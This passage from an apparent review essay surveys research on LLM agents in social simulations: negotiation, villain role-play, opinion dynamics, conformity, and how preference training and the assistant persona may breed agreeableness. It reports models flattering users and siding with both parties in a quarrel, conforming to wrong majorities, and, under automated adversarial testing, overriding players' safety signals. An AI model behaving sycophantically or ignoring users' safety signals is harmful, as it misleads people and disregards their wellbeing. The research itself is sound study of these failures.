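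In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (AAAI 2026), Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues compared 248 of these human disputes with disputes between agents. They gave the agents the same story and personalities drawn from the same distribution as the human players', each described with 15 adjectives. GPT-4o then labelled what people and agents said. Proposals, concessions and appeals to needs counted as cooperative, while threats, accusations and appeals to rules counted as competitive.

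| | People | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions, share of statements | about 9% | about 15% | about 11% | about 16% |
| Threats and accusations, share of statements | about 5% | about 4% | about 12% | about 5% |
| Answered a cooperative move with another | 69.2% | 89.8% | 73.7% | 88.5% |
| Answered a competitive move with another | 34.8% | 13.1% | 26.4% | 48.8% |
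| Turned competitive after a move that was not | 22.7% | 10.9% | 16.5% | 41.7% |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o mini all conceded more than people did, and they began conceding earlier in the argument. They had little else in common. Claude was much milder than people, while Gemini made over twice as many threats as people did and GPT-4o mini escalated nearly twice as often.

The extra concessions are weaker evidence than they look. The prompt in the appendix to *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* told agents to offer "at least one compromise or concession" whenever they rejected an offer, and to change strategy if the other side clearly refused something. An agent that followed these instructions would concede a lot, whatever its temperament. But all the models had the same prompt, so the instructions don't explain why they differed so much in threats and escalation.

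The agents also exaggerated the effect of being described as "agreeable". In all three models, agents with more agreeable personalities got worse outcomes for themselves, whereas no personality trait predicted the outcome among people. A researcher who adds agreeable characters to a simulation may therefore find that they do worse in arguments than agreeable people in this dataset did.

An earlier study of the same dispute by the same group measured anger, which the AAAI paper did not. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to score how angry each message was. All four models they tested wrote angrier messages than people did. People averaged 0.29 on the overall measure, compared with about 0.47 for GPT-4.1, the closest model, and about 0.65 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

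Yet Claude's characters always stayed to work something out in a dispute, even after complaining bitterly about their reputations. People walked away in 13% of cases, GPT-4.1 mini in 18%, GPT-4.1 in 22% and Gemini in 53%.

The classifier may exaggerate the anger. In one of Claude's dialogues, the buyer says that both sides feel hurt and offers to remove a review in return for an apology "for calling me those terrible names". This is a peace offer, but the classifier scored its anger at 0.83 out of 1, probably because it mentions the insult. The people were also acting, and may not have felt strongly about an imaginary jersey. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models won't quarrel, and Gemini's walkouts don't depend on the classifier.

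### Playing villains and egoists

Fiction offers a more direct test, because the persona demands bad behaviour. For their Moral RolePlay benchmark, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, took 800 characters from scenes in novels, 200 for each of four moral types. They told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it the character's profile and the scene. A judge model then listed everything out of character and rated each lapse from 1 to 5:

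score = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of all lapses) − 0.1 × (worst lapse) + 0.15 × (number of turns)

Averaged over the models, moral paragons such as Jean Valjean scored 3.21 and flawed but good characters 3.14. Egoists, who put their own interests first without being malicious, scored 2.71, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon scored 2.62. Most of the drop comes between the flawed characters and the egoists. The egoists' low score is more worrying for social simulation than the villains', since nearly all studies need some self-interested people and few need villains.

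The models often made villains too crude. In one scene, the fairy queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of the paranoid king Erawan. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve gave away valuable information and Erawan shoved her. GLM-4.6, which had the best villain score at 2.96, wrote a wary exchange of hints and provocations. Claude's version has more open conflict but is much less true to the characters.

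Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. Their evidence is mixed. Negative traits had a higher average penalty than positive ones (3.41 against 3.16). But among the moral paragons, loyal characters had a penalty of 3.43, about the same as manipulative egoists, and no developer trains models to be disloyal. Yi and colleagues also point to the Claude models' low rankings as villains, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max had the two lowest scores. The difference between violent and scheming characters doesn't fully explain the results either, since the models did well with Begbie, the thug in *Trainspotting*, but worst of all with John Beecham, the violent killer in *The Alienist*.

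The basic result has held up in newer models. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi et al., 2026) tested five open models on 211 characters, about half of them immoral. Interview scores averaged about 4.7 for moral characters and 4.4 for immoral ones. One of the five interview criteria was control of toxicity, so models may have lost marks for playing nasty villains convincingly. The gap was larger in scenes between several characters, which had no such criterion. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 44.8 in mostly moral scenes and 35.6 in mostly immoral ones.

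Jun and colleagues also rewrote moral characters as immoral ones while keeping their personal details. Scores in the scenes fell by about 20 points, so the difficulty comes from the immoral content rather than the particular characters in each group. The models still managed surface traits such as extraversion. They had most trouble with characters' goals and moral values, which fits the Maeve scene, where the model conveyed her hostility but lost track of what she wanted.

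### Hostility is easier than refusal

It is not hard to get hostile language from a model. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that assigning a persona can make a model's output more toxic. Some models stay hostile for too long. In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had models play a menacing game character who must stay in role but respect a player's safety signals. A program simulated the users and searched for plausible behaviour that would make the models break these rules.

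Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of conversations, especially when players used the game's controls or stepped outside the story. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B made the opposite mistake, overriding the player's safety signals in 58% and 62% of conversations.

Qwen3-32B did much worse when its role required it to withhold help. As a tutor who must not hand over complete solutions, it clearly broke that rule in 83.6% of conversations. As a job interviewer, it clearly broke the rules on structured assessment in 81.1%, for instance by supplying an answer it was supposed to withhold. These rates would be lower with ordinary users, because the program deliberately searched for failures. But the same search found both that the model kept menacing players who had signalled distress and that it gave students the answers when they asked.

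Ghate and colleagues suggest that role-play fails where the role conflicts with the model's default behavior, which for most roles is to help the person asking. The rest of the evidence fits this fairly well. With a suitable persona or prompt, agents can produce insults, threats, low offers and walkouts. They are less reliable when a character has to pursue its own interests quietly, for example by hiding a minimum price, deceiving a rival or turning down a reasonable request. Isabella's trouble declining a Shakespeare reading in Smallville is an example of this.

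## Why do groups of agents converge on one opinion?

Groups of agents can come to agree in at least three ways. Each agent may move towards the average of its neighbours' opinions, each may switch to whatever most of the others say, or all of them may drift to an opinion the underlying model tends to produce anyway. Experiments have found all three, and how much each contributes depends on the model, the topic and whether the agents exchange numbers or arguments. All three lead to much the same result, so agreement in a simulated town doesn't show that its inhabitants are too agreeable. They may have drifted to the same opinion without influencing each other.

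### The averaging model

In the simplest model of opinion change, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each agent's opinion is a number, and the agent moves part of the way towards its neighbours' average:

new opinion = own + g × (neighbours' average − own)

An agent with g = 0 ignores its neighbours, and one with g = 1 adopts their average outright.

Suppose three agents rate a proposal at 10, 40 and 100 out of 100. They all hear each other, and in each round every agent moves a fraction g = 0.4 of the way towards its neighbours' average. The first agent's neighbours average 70, so it moves up by 0.4 × 60 = 24 points, to 34. The other two move to 46 and 70. In the second round, the first agent's neighbours average 58, so it moves to 43.6, while the others move to 48.4 and 58. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions shrinks from 90 points to 36 and then to 14.4. The group's average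 stays at 50, and all three opinions converge on it.

With a smaller g, they would still get there, but more slowly. The same is true of any group in which a chain of neighbours links everyone to everyone else. Averaging agents therefore don't have to be easily swayed to reach a consensus, as long as they keep talking.

The group stays divided only under additional assumptions. Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 model ties each agent to its original opinion by replacing "own" on the right-hand side with the agent's starting opinion. The same three agents then settle at 30, 45 and 75. The group can also stay divided if agents ignore anyone whose opinion is too far from their own, which leaves separate clusters, or if the network has no links between the camps. The camps move further apart only if agents move away from those they disagree with, which means g is negative.

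### Averaging or the model's own opinion?

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measured g in five models by showing an agent a neighbour's opinion at different points on a scale from 0 to 100 and recording how far the agent's own answer followed. The values were lowest for Claude Opus 4.8 (0.15) and GPT-5.5 (0.18) and highest for DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.43).

An impersonal number in the prompt had nearly the same effect as a neighbour's opinion (0.50 versus 0.47 in DeepSeek, 0.09 versus 0.11 in Claude). This kind of averaging doesn't look much like sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, because an impersonal number doesn't come from anyone the model could please.

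To separate averaging from drift, Yang started groups at different average opinions and looked at where they ended. If agents average, a group that starts 10 points higher also ends 10 points higher. If they drift to an opinion that the model already holds, every group ends in the same place. A mixture of the two gives:

final average = (1 − k) × starting average + k × model's own opinion

Here k is 0 for pure averaging and 1 for pure drift. A plot of final averages against starting averages has a slope of 1 − k. Averaging should also leave the group's average roughly where it began. The table shows how far the average shifted, in points out of 100.

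| Topic | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work, social media, nuclear power, GMO safety | −0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +1.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable topics, groups of all four models moved toward the average of their members' opinions. On settled facts, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups moved most of the way to rejecting the false claim, whatever their starting opinions. The Gemini groups still moved toward the average, even on the shape of the Earth.

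The correct answer to the flat-Earth question is at the end of the scale, where opinions can move in only one direction, so Yang also tested facts with an answer in the middle. One was the share of the Earth's surface covered by water, about 71%. Qwen, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups moved to roughly that figure whether they started at 15 or 90. DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting average.

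This test is worse at distinguishing averaging from majority-following, because in both cases the group's final opinion depends on its initial opinions. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary how many neighbours hold each opinion, as the studies of majorities below do.

### Two opposed communities

Yang also put agents into two communities, one with low opinions and one with high. With no special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank in all five models, to between 38% and 55% of its original size. In every model, an agent with strong opinions who faced a hostile neighbour either moved towards the neighbour's opinion or stayed put. When Yang prompted the agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, the gap ended at 102% to 109% of its original size.

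Agents sometimes fail to converge even when no one tells them not to. In another of Yang's experiments, six agents exchanged written arguments instead of numbers for four rounds. The Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended with a spread of 3 to 5 points, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups were still 59 to 76 points apart.

DeepSeek had moved furthest towards a single neighbour's number, but it hardly responded to a group's written arguments. Claude and GPT-5.5 had moved least towards a single neighbour's number, but they responded most to the group. Across sixteen models, responsiveness to a group's written arguments predicted fairly well how far apart the agents in a society would end up, with more responsive models tending to end closer together (a correlation of −0.70). Responsiveness to one neighbour's number ranked the five original models in the wrong order. Four rounds is short, and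 the divided groups might have converged later. Still, a researcher can't assume that a model will yield as readily in one setting as it does in another.

### Drifting to the truth, or to a falsehood

An earlier, much-cited experiment found that agents converge on the truth. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and spread their opinions evenly from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). The topics all had known answers, such as whether global warming is a government conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another read it and reacted, and a separate model scored the reaction.

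Across fifteen topics, the agents' average opinion of false claims fell from 0 to −1.33, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of opinions, fell from 1.49 to 0.60. Chuang and colleagues attributed this to the model's strong bias towards accurate information. With true claims, the average rose only to 0.52, so the agents rejected falsehoods more firmly than they accepted truths.

Yang objects that this account treats one kind of convergence as the only kind, since agents move towards the truth only on settled facts and only in some models. Chuang and colleagues chose only topics with a known answer, so their study could not show what agents do when there isn't one.

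On open questions, the averaging model predicted how quickly agents converged, but not which opinion they converged on. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss topics such as bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia for 80 rounds. Disagreement shrank exponentially, and the time it took to halve closely matched what the averaging model predicts from the shape of the network. But the model predicted the final opinion (for, neutral or against) correctly only 32% of the time, about the same as random guessing (33%). Groups that started in favour of bitcoin could still turn against it, and groups discussing veganism tended to end in favour of it.

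This is hard to reconcile with Yang's result that agents average faithfully on debatable topics. The models and topics were different, and Yazici and colleagues used written statements rather than numbers. The length of the discussion may also matter, because a drift of a fraction of a point per round would be hard to see in a short experiment but could decide the outcome after 80 rounds.

Groups of agents don't always converge on the truth. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested groups of twelve agents on four kinds of network, using eight small models. On false claims, groups of Qwen2.5 7B agents ended with an average confidence of 73% that the claim was true, compared with 79% for Gemma 3 4B and 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the network moved this average by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82.

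In the two smallest Qwen models, exchanges raised the agents' confidence in a claim by about the same amount whether it was true or false. Dhayalkar calls this assent rather than evidence gathering. Of the drifts in these experiments, this one most resembles agreeableness, although the agents were agreeing with a statement rather than giving way to each other.

The most direct way to measure drift is to run the same agents alone. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) did this with 25 agents, run on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, that discussed four contested topics for ten rounds. In the solo runs, each agent read only its own earlier replies, yet the agents' opinions lost 44% of their variance on average. The groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, so interaction also had an effect. Without the solo runs, the whole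 loss would have looked like social influence.

### When do agents polarise?

Researchers use "polarisation" both for a population splitting into opposed camps and for a whole group moving together to an extreme. Fadel and colleagues found that groups ended more extreme than solo agents, and in 53 of the 108 group runs every agent that took a side ended on the same one. The agents neither met in the middle, as averaging would predict, nor split into camps. The groups lost diversity even though some agents had instructions to show confirmation bias.

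Agents can keep different opinions if all of them are given a strong enough instruction to favor information that fits their beliefs. When Chuang and colleagues told agents they were "more likely to believe" supporting information, the final standard deviation of opinions on false claims rose from 0.60 to 0.87. When they told agents to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs", it rose to 1.24, and opinions on true claims ended as spread out as they had started. Agents that follow the stronger instruction have no reason to change their minds. Researchers can therefore produce a divided society by instruction, but this does not show that the division has the same cause as it does among people.

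Other studies report that camps survive, or even form, without this kind of prompt, and the result can depend heavily on the rule for updating opinions. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. Half began at each end of a seven-point scale. In each exchange, one agent argued its position and the other accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. The software moved the listener's opinion one step closer to the speaker's if the listener accepted the argument, and one step further away if it rejected it.

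This rule makes g negative by design. An agent that is merely unpersuaded by an argument becomes more extreme, whereas Yang's agents stated their new opinion themselves and could reject an argument without changing their opinion.

Even with this rule, the two models behaved very differently. Gemma 3 4B agents kept their 50/50 split almost perfectly for 100 rounds. Llama 3.2 3B agents drifted towards agreeing with the statement. When the two camps had many links between them, this happened even if 70% of the agents had started out strongly opposed. Gemma's result is ambiguous because its agents started at the ends of the scale, where rejecting an argument can't push them any further. Their opinions would have stayed the same whether they rejected every argument or ignored every one. When Cau and colleagues told the agents how their neighbours' opinions were distributed, Gemma's camps began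 to shift too, at least where they had many links between them.

Dhayalkar reports something closer to spontaneous repulsion, which seems to contradict Yang. When two opinions differed by at least 30 points, between 5% and 24% of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the other agent's position. Some of this repulsion is probably drift, because the models also changed their answers when they received no message, and a model that drifts upwards by itself will appear to move away from any agent with a lower opinion. Dhayalkar's models were also far smaller than Yang's.

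### Yielding to a majority

Conformity is easiest to see when the majority is plainly wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after actors had all given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that conformity was about 32%, but fell to about 5.5% when one actor gave the right answer.

*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapted the experiment for twelve open models that can read images. The models compared lines, colours or numbers of dots. The tests used only images that a model answered correctly with certainty when alone, and added wrong answers from other "participants" to the prompt. People's error rate typically levels off at 30% to 40% once three or four others are wrong. Most of the models' error rates kept rising as the group grew, and some models ended up giving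 the wrong answer almost every time.

The models resembled people in other ways. When a fifth of the other participants answered correctly, conformity dropped markedly, and when half did, it almost vanished. Conformity increased as the task became harder. Wrong answers from scientists or judges had more influence than wrong answers from children or chatbots, so these results may apply less well to groups made up entirely of chatbots.

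People sometimes conform because others may know better and sometimes to avoid standing out, and psychologists treat these as distinct. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave the most weight to groups labelled as experts. It argues that models follow a learned rule of treating expertise as evidence, since they risk no embarrassment. But Bellina and colleagues found that most of their models conformed more when told that other participants would see their answer, although this has no bearing on which line is longer. The models may have learned this pattern from human writing too, so it isn't proof of anything like social pressure, but it doesn't fit the idea that they simply weigh evidence.

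Another replication, *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), found that Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B followed a unanimous wrong majority in less than 1% of trials. A third model, gpt-oss-120B, also ignored the majority when the prompt presented the task as routine, but conformed when the prompt named the experiment, possibly because it was reproducing a famous result.

This is a serious problem for Asch tests, because the original experiment is in psychology textbooks and therefore probably in the training data. But it doesn't mean all such conformity is an artefact. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked frontier models a single question many times, before and after showing them a false consensus. The distribution of answers shifted, which confirms that newer models also conform. How often they do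 so depends on the model and on how the researchers describe the task.

### Populations of fifty

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), an early version of a study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, uses a simpler experiment to test whether agents can agree when there is no correct answer and no information favours either option. As Dolan (2026) describes in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, each of 50 agents held one of two random letters, saw a list of everyone else's, and chose again. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents always reached unanimity, and groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never did. Averaging can't explain the agreement, because there is no halfway point between two letters, and neither can drift, because the researchers chose letters that the models had no reason to prefer. The remaining explanation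 is that the agents follow the majority.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with real opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", so that the majority could conflict with the model's own leaning. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. One formula described nearly all the results:

probability of choosing A = ½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)])

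Here m is the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B, β is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and h is the model's own bias towards A. The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

With β = 2 and a bias of h = 0.2, an agent picks A 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 17% of the time if 80% of the others support B. A group that starts evenly divided will therefore move to A. If nearly everyone starts on B, however, each agent that updates sees a large majority for B and usually joins it, so the group settles with about 94% on B. The group moves to A only if fewer than roughly 70% start on B. With a bias of 0.3, a majority for B would always dissolve eventually.

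In the simulations with 50 agents, Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even split, they always converged on self-identification. When 70% started with biological sex classification, some runs ended on each option, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed with it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model always converged on renewable energy. Llama 3.1 8B agents converged on self-identification from every starting split.

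De Marzo and colleagues calculated that over 60% of the opinion pairs could trap a group of Gemma 3 27B agents in a state opposite to the model's usual preference, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30% for GPT-5 Mini. They then started groups with 95% of agents on the unfavoured side, and the formula correctly predicted for which pairs the group would stay there and for which it would return to the usual preference. A large enough bloc of agents that never change their minds could also tip a group into such a state, and the group stayed there after the bloc left.

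They call these states "misaligned", meaning only that the group holds the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. This is not always alarming, since the list of opinions includes cats and dogs. The prompt also made conformity easy. Each agent saw the other agents' opinions and had to give the one it wanted to support, without seeing any arguments or a reminder of its own previous choice. The researchers had also switched off or minimised reasoning in several models, including Gemini and GPT-5 Mini.

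Majority-following can also amplify a model's bias. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents choose stocks and then revise their portfolios after seeing each other's. When the model's sampling temperature, which controls how random its answers are, was low, a modest initial preference for American companies became a group consensus within one or two rounds. This was less likely at higher temperatures and, in related experiments, in groups that mixed different agents. A biased consensus is therefore more likely in a simulation that runs every character on the same model at a low temperature.

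Unlike De Marzo's agents, Smallville's characters have personas and memories. These could tie them to their original opinions, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's model, but it is less clear whether they do. Yang found that when agents converged, the opinion they held on to was almost entirely the one they had stated in the previous round, rather than the one they had started with.

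## How could training for helpfulness make characters agreeable?

The usual explanation for over-cooperation is spillover from training. Developers train a model to help its users, and the model stays agreeable when it writes the words of a café owner or a rival negotiator. Several mechanisms could cause this, and each would lead to different behavior. Most experiments so far can't rule out explanations unrelated to helpfulness, such as the wording of the prompt or the design of an agent's memory.

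### Copying a courteous helper

The example answers in instruction tuning are mostly courteous and compliant, so a model that learns to produce them learns that manner too. Nothing in the examples restricts it to conversations with real users, so the model may also give it to the characters it plays.

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that making models more helpful can make them worse stand-ins for people, because assistants tend to be positive and subservient in ways most people are not. They suggest this may explain why GPT-4 is more trusting than people in economic games and why, unlike people, it follows a simple instruction to trust the other player. They attribute these tendencies to instruction tuning, a term they also use for training on human ratings. This is an argument rather than a finding, since none of the simulation studies they reviewed explicitly discussed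 sycophancy.

If examples alone are enough to make characters agreeable, the effect should appear after instruction tuning, before anyone has rated an answer. Zhou and colleagues came close to showing this with their haggling agents, which reached far more deals after fine-tuning on agreeable dialogues. But their model had already been through preference training, and dialogues between characters are much more like a simulation than an assistant's answers are.

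### How preference training enlarges a mild preference

Preference training makes an answer more or less likely depending on how much raters like it. In the ideal case, the result follows a simple formula:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

The reward is the answer's score from a model that has learned to predict the ratings, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. β sets the weight of that penalty, so a small β allows large changes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) bases its analysis on this formula, but uses β for what is 1/β here. The formula assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

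Suppose that when a neighbour makes a suggestion, a character simulated by the base model accepts 60% of the time, declines politely 30% of the time and declines bluntly 10% of the time, and that β is 0.5.

| Response | Before | Reward | exp(reward / 0.5) | Before × exp(reward / 0.5) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 60% | 1 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 84% |
| Declines politely | 30% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 15.5% |
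| Declines bluntly | 10% | −1 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.3% |

Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can make a character much more agreeable. In the most common method, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The gap of 0.5 between accepting and declining politely means that raters prefer acceptance only 62% of the time, yet training raises the ratio of acceptances to polite refusals from 2:1 to about 5.4:1.

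The effect is larger over a whole simulation. If the character responds to each suggestion independently, the chance that it accepts ten in a row rises from 0.6% to 18%.

Blunt refusals become about 39 times rarer, while polite refusals only halve. The formula multiplies the probabilities of two answers with the same reward by the same factor, however rare each answer is. But an answer that is already uncommon and has a low reward can become too rare to appear in a simulation. Over ten suggestions, the chance of at least one blunt refusal falls from 65% to 2.5%.

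Training for helpfulness is likely to discourage retaliation in repeated games. A rater who sees one hostile message has good reason to mark it down, and doesn't see the later benefit of the partner no longer cheating.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument. Raters approve of answers that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but people in strategic situations also bluff and retaliate. Preference training may therefore shift a model from what people do towards what they endorse. If so, post-trained models should misjudge people most in long interactions, where past slights and favours matter, and least in one-off decisions.

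This depends on whether the rewards favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested this with factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so corrections usually scored higher.

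They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the results more sycophantic where the rewards favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where they favoured correction. Preference training can therefore make a model either more or less agreeable. When raters judge answers to a factual question, they can weigh truth against flattery. They have no such reason to prefer a character who turns down a Shakespeare reading, so the rewards may favour agreement more often in small talk than in these tests.

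The effect of training also depends on the starting model. Under the same rewards, a character who accepted 1% of suggestions and politely declined the rest would still accept only 2.7% after training. Under this formula, training changes behavior most when the starting model could easily have either accepted or declined, so a character with a detailed and stubborn persona should change less than one described in a few vague lines.

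### Sycophancy and social desirability

Raters may favour an agreeable answer because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistaken belief, and both lead to sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers.

Most tests of sycophancy use questions with a right answer. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied saving face, which is closer to village life. Sociologists use the term for protecting the image a person would like to have. When a user admitted to pretending to be broke in front of a girlfriend, GPT-4o replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

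Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models validated the user's feelings in 72% of cases, compared with 22% for people, and avoided giving direct guidance in 84%, compared with 21%. The researchers also gave the models both sides of the same quarrels, with the user as the wronged party in one version and the wrongdoer in the other. In 48% of cases, a model told both users they were not in the wrong. The data that developers use for preference training also rewarded sycophantic answers.

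The human advice came from strangers, who have less reason than neighbours to spare someone's feelings, so the gap would probably be smaller in a real town. Still, a model that sides with whoever is speaking would produce characters like Tom Moreno in Smallville, who praised Sam Moore's candidacy to Sam but not to Isabella.

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from yielding out of uncertainty, in which a model without a firm answer treats someone else's opinion as evidence. A model that yields only out of uncertainty should keep its answer when that answer is firm, while a sycophantic model would give way even then. Isabella's short persona probably gave the model little information about English literature, so uncertainty could explain her sudden interest in it quite well.

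*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a given model's sycophancy also depends on the number of turns, the kind of feedback and the chances to reconsider. Reasoning models gave in about 17% of the time and other models about 22%, so reasoning helped only a little. Characters in a simulated town talk for many turns and often revise their plans, so they have many chances to give in.

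People often answer personality questionnaires in ways that make them look good, a related tendency that psychologists call social desirability bias. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) describes how Johannes Eichstaedt and Aadesh Salecha gave language models a 100-question personality test. After about five questions in a row, the models' answers began to shift towards extroversion, conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Salecha compares this to an average person suddenly scoring in the 90th percentile for extroversion. When the researchers told a model that it was taking a personality test, the shift appeared from the start.

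Shuffling or paraphrasing the questions did not reduce the bias, so the models were probably not reciting memorised answers. They may still have learned from human writing how people present themselves in such tests. Eichstaedt suspects both the training text and RLHF, though he points out that nobody rewarded the models for answering personality tests this way. Salecha thinks it would be very hard to trace the bias to one stage of training.

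A character may therefore seem agreeable on a personality questionnaire, however it behaves in the simulation. Eichstaedt suggests using behavioural tasks instead, such as games in which the model has to share money or trust someone.

### The assistant beneath the persona

Post-training also gives a model a default character, the assistant, which it plays when nobody has assigned it another. A model playing a café owner in a simulation might still behave like the assistant, with only the name changed.

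In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how three open models represent the assistant character. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes while it produces text. The roles' activations differed most in how closely they resembled the assistant's. The researchers subtracted the roles' average activations from those of the default assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Shifting a model's activations along this axis towards the assistant made harmful answers less common, even when the prompt assigned a harmful persona.

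They then shifted two base models, which had no assistant training, in the same direction. The models more often completed sentences such as "I would describe myself as" with words like friendly, kind and helpful, and wrote more about supportive jobs such as therapist. The assistant therefore seems to build on helpful human characters that the model had already learned from its training text. If so, training on instruction examples without pleasantries could still make a model agreeable, because the people who give such help in the training text tend to be kind.

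The default character varies by model. Llama's assistant was close to traits such as generous, diplomatic and supportive, while Gemma's was closer to calm and methodical. If this mechanism is right, some models should produce warmer characters than others, even from identical personas.

A model can keep the assistant's traits when it is given another role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) separated the activations of a small Gemma model into individual features and tested what each one did. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5% of samples, whether the model was answering as the assistant or playing a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. When the model wrote a story, nearly all the features linked to the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples.

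This suggests that a model keeps more of the assistant's traits when a prompt tells it "You are Isabella" than when it writes a story about her. But a user was expressing an emotion to the model only in the role-play samples, so the difference is partly due to the study's design. The suggestion also fits poorly with Zhou and colleagues' haggling experiment, in which a single model writing the whole dialogue reached far more deals than separate agents did. If story characters are less agreeable because they lack the assistant's traits, the single model's scripts should have contained more failed deals. However, that model knew both sides' prices, which may have outweighed the effect.

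An agent can also stop playing its persona altogether. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated a personal agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, that began to refer to Paul as somebody else. The software had sent Paul's persona only at the start of the session, so later requests contained the whole conversation but not the persona.

When Fraile Navarro recreated this with automated check-ins before a human message, the agent failed in 37 of 40 sessions. It never failed in 20 sessions when the software sent the persona every time. Some agents seemed to recover after the user corrected them, but 17 of 18 then still identified themselves as the underlying assistant. A human exchange with plenty of detail about Paul could also keep the agent in character for a while, and did so in all 20 sessions, even without the persona.

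The study used one model and measured identity, not agreeableness. A similar experiment could remove a stubborn character's persona halfway through a simulation and later restore it. If the agreeableness comes from the assistant, the character should say yes more often without the persona and become stubborn again once it is restored.

Lu and colleagues found that models also drifted away from the assistant when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature, and that their position on the axis depended mostly on the latest message. This may partly explain why agents could sound so angry in the dispute over the basketball jersey, although nobody measured their activations there. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of social simulations, describe both kinds of failure. Some characters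 slide back to generic, socially approved answers, while others become caricatures when researchers enforce the persona more strongly.

### Does an agent treat its partner as a user?

Sycophancy is a tendency to please users, but the format of the conversation may explain how it could extend to other characters, such as Isabella's neighbours. Chat models learn from conversations with two labelled roles, user and assistant. If the software connecting two agents labels each one's messages as user messages for the other, a negotiator receives its rival's demands in the same role as requests from the person it was trained to help.

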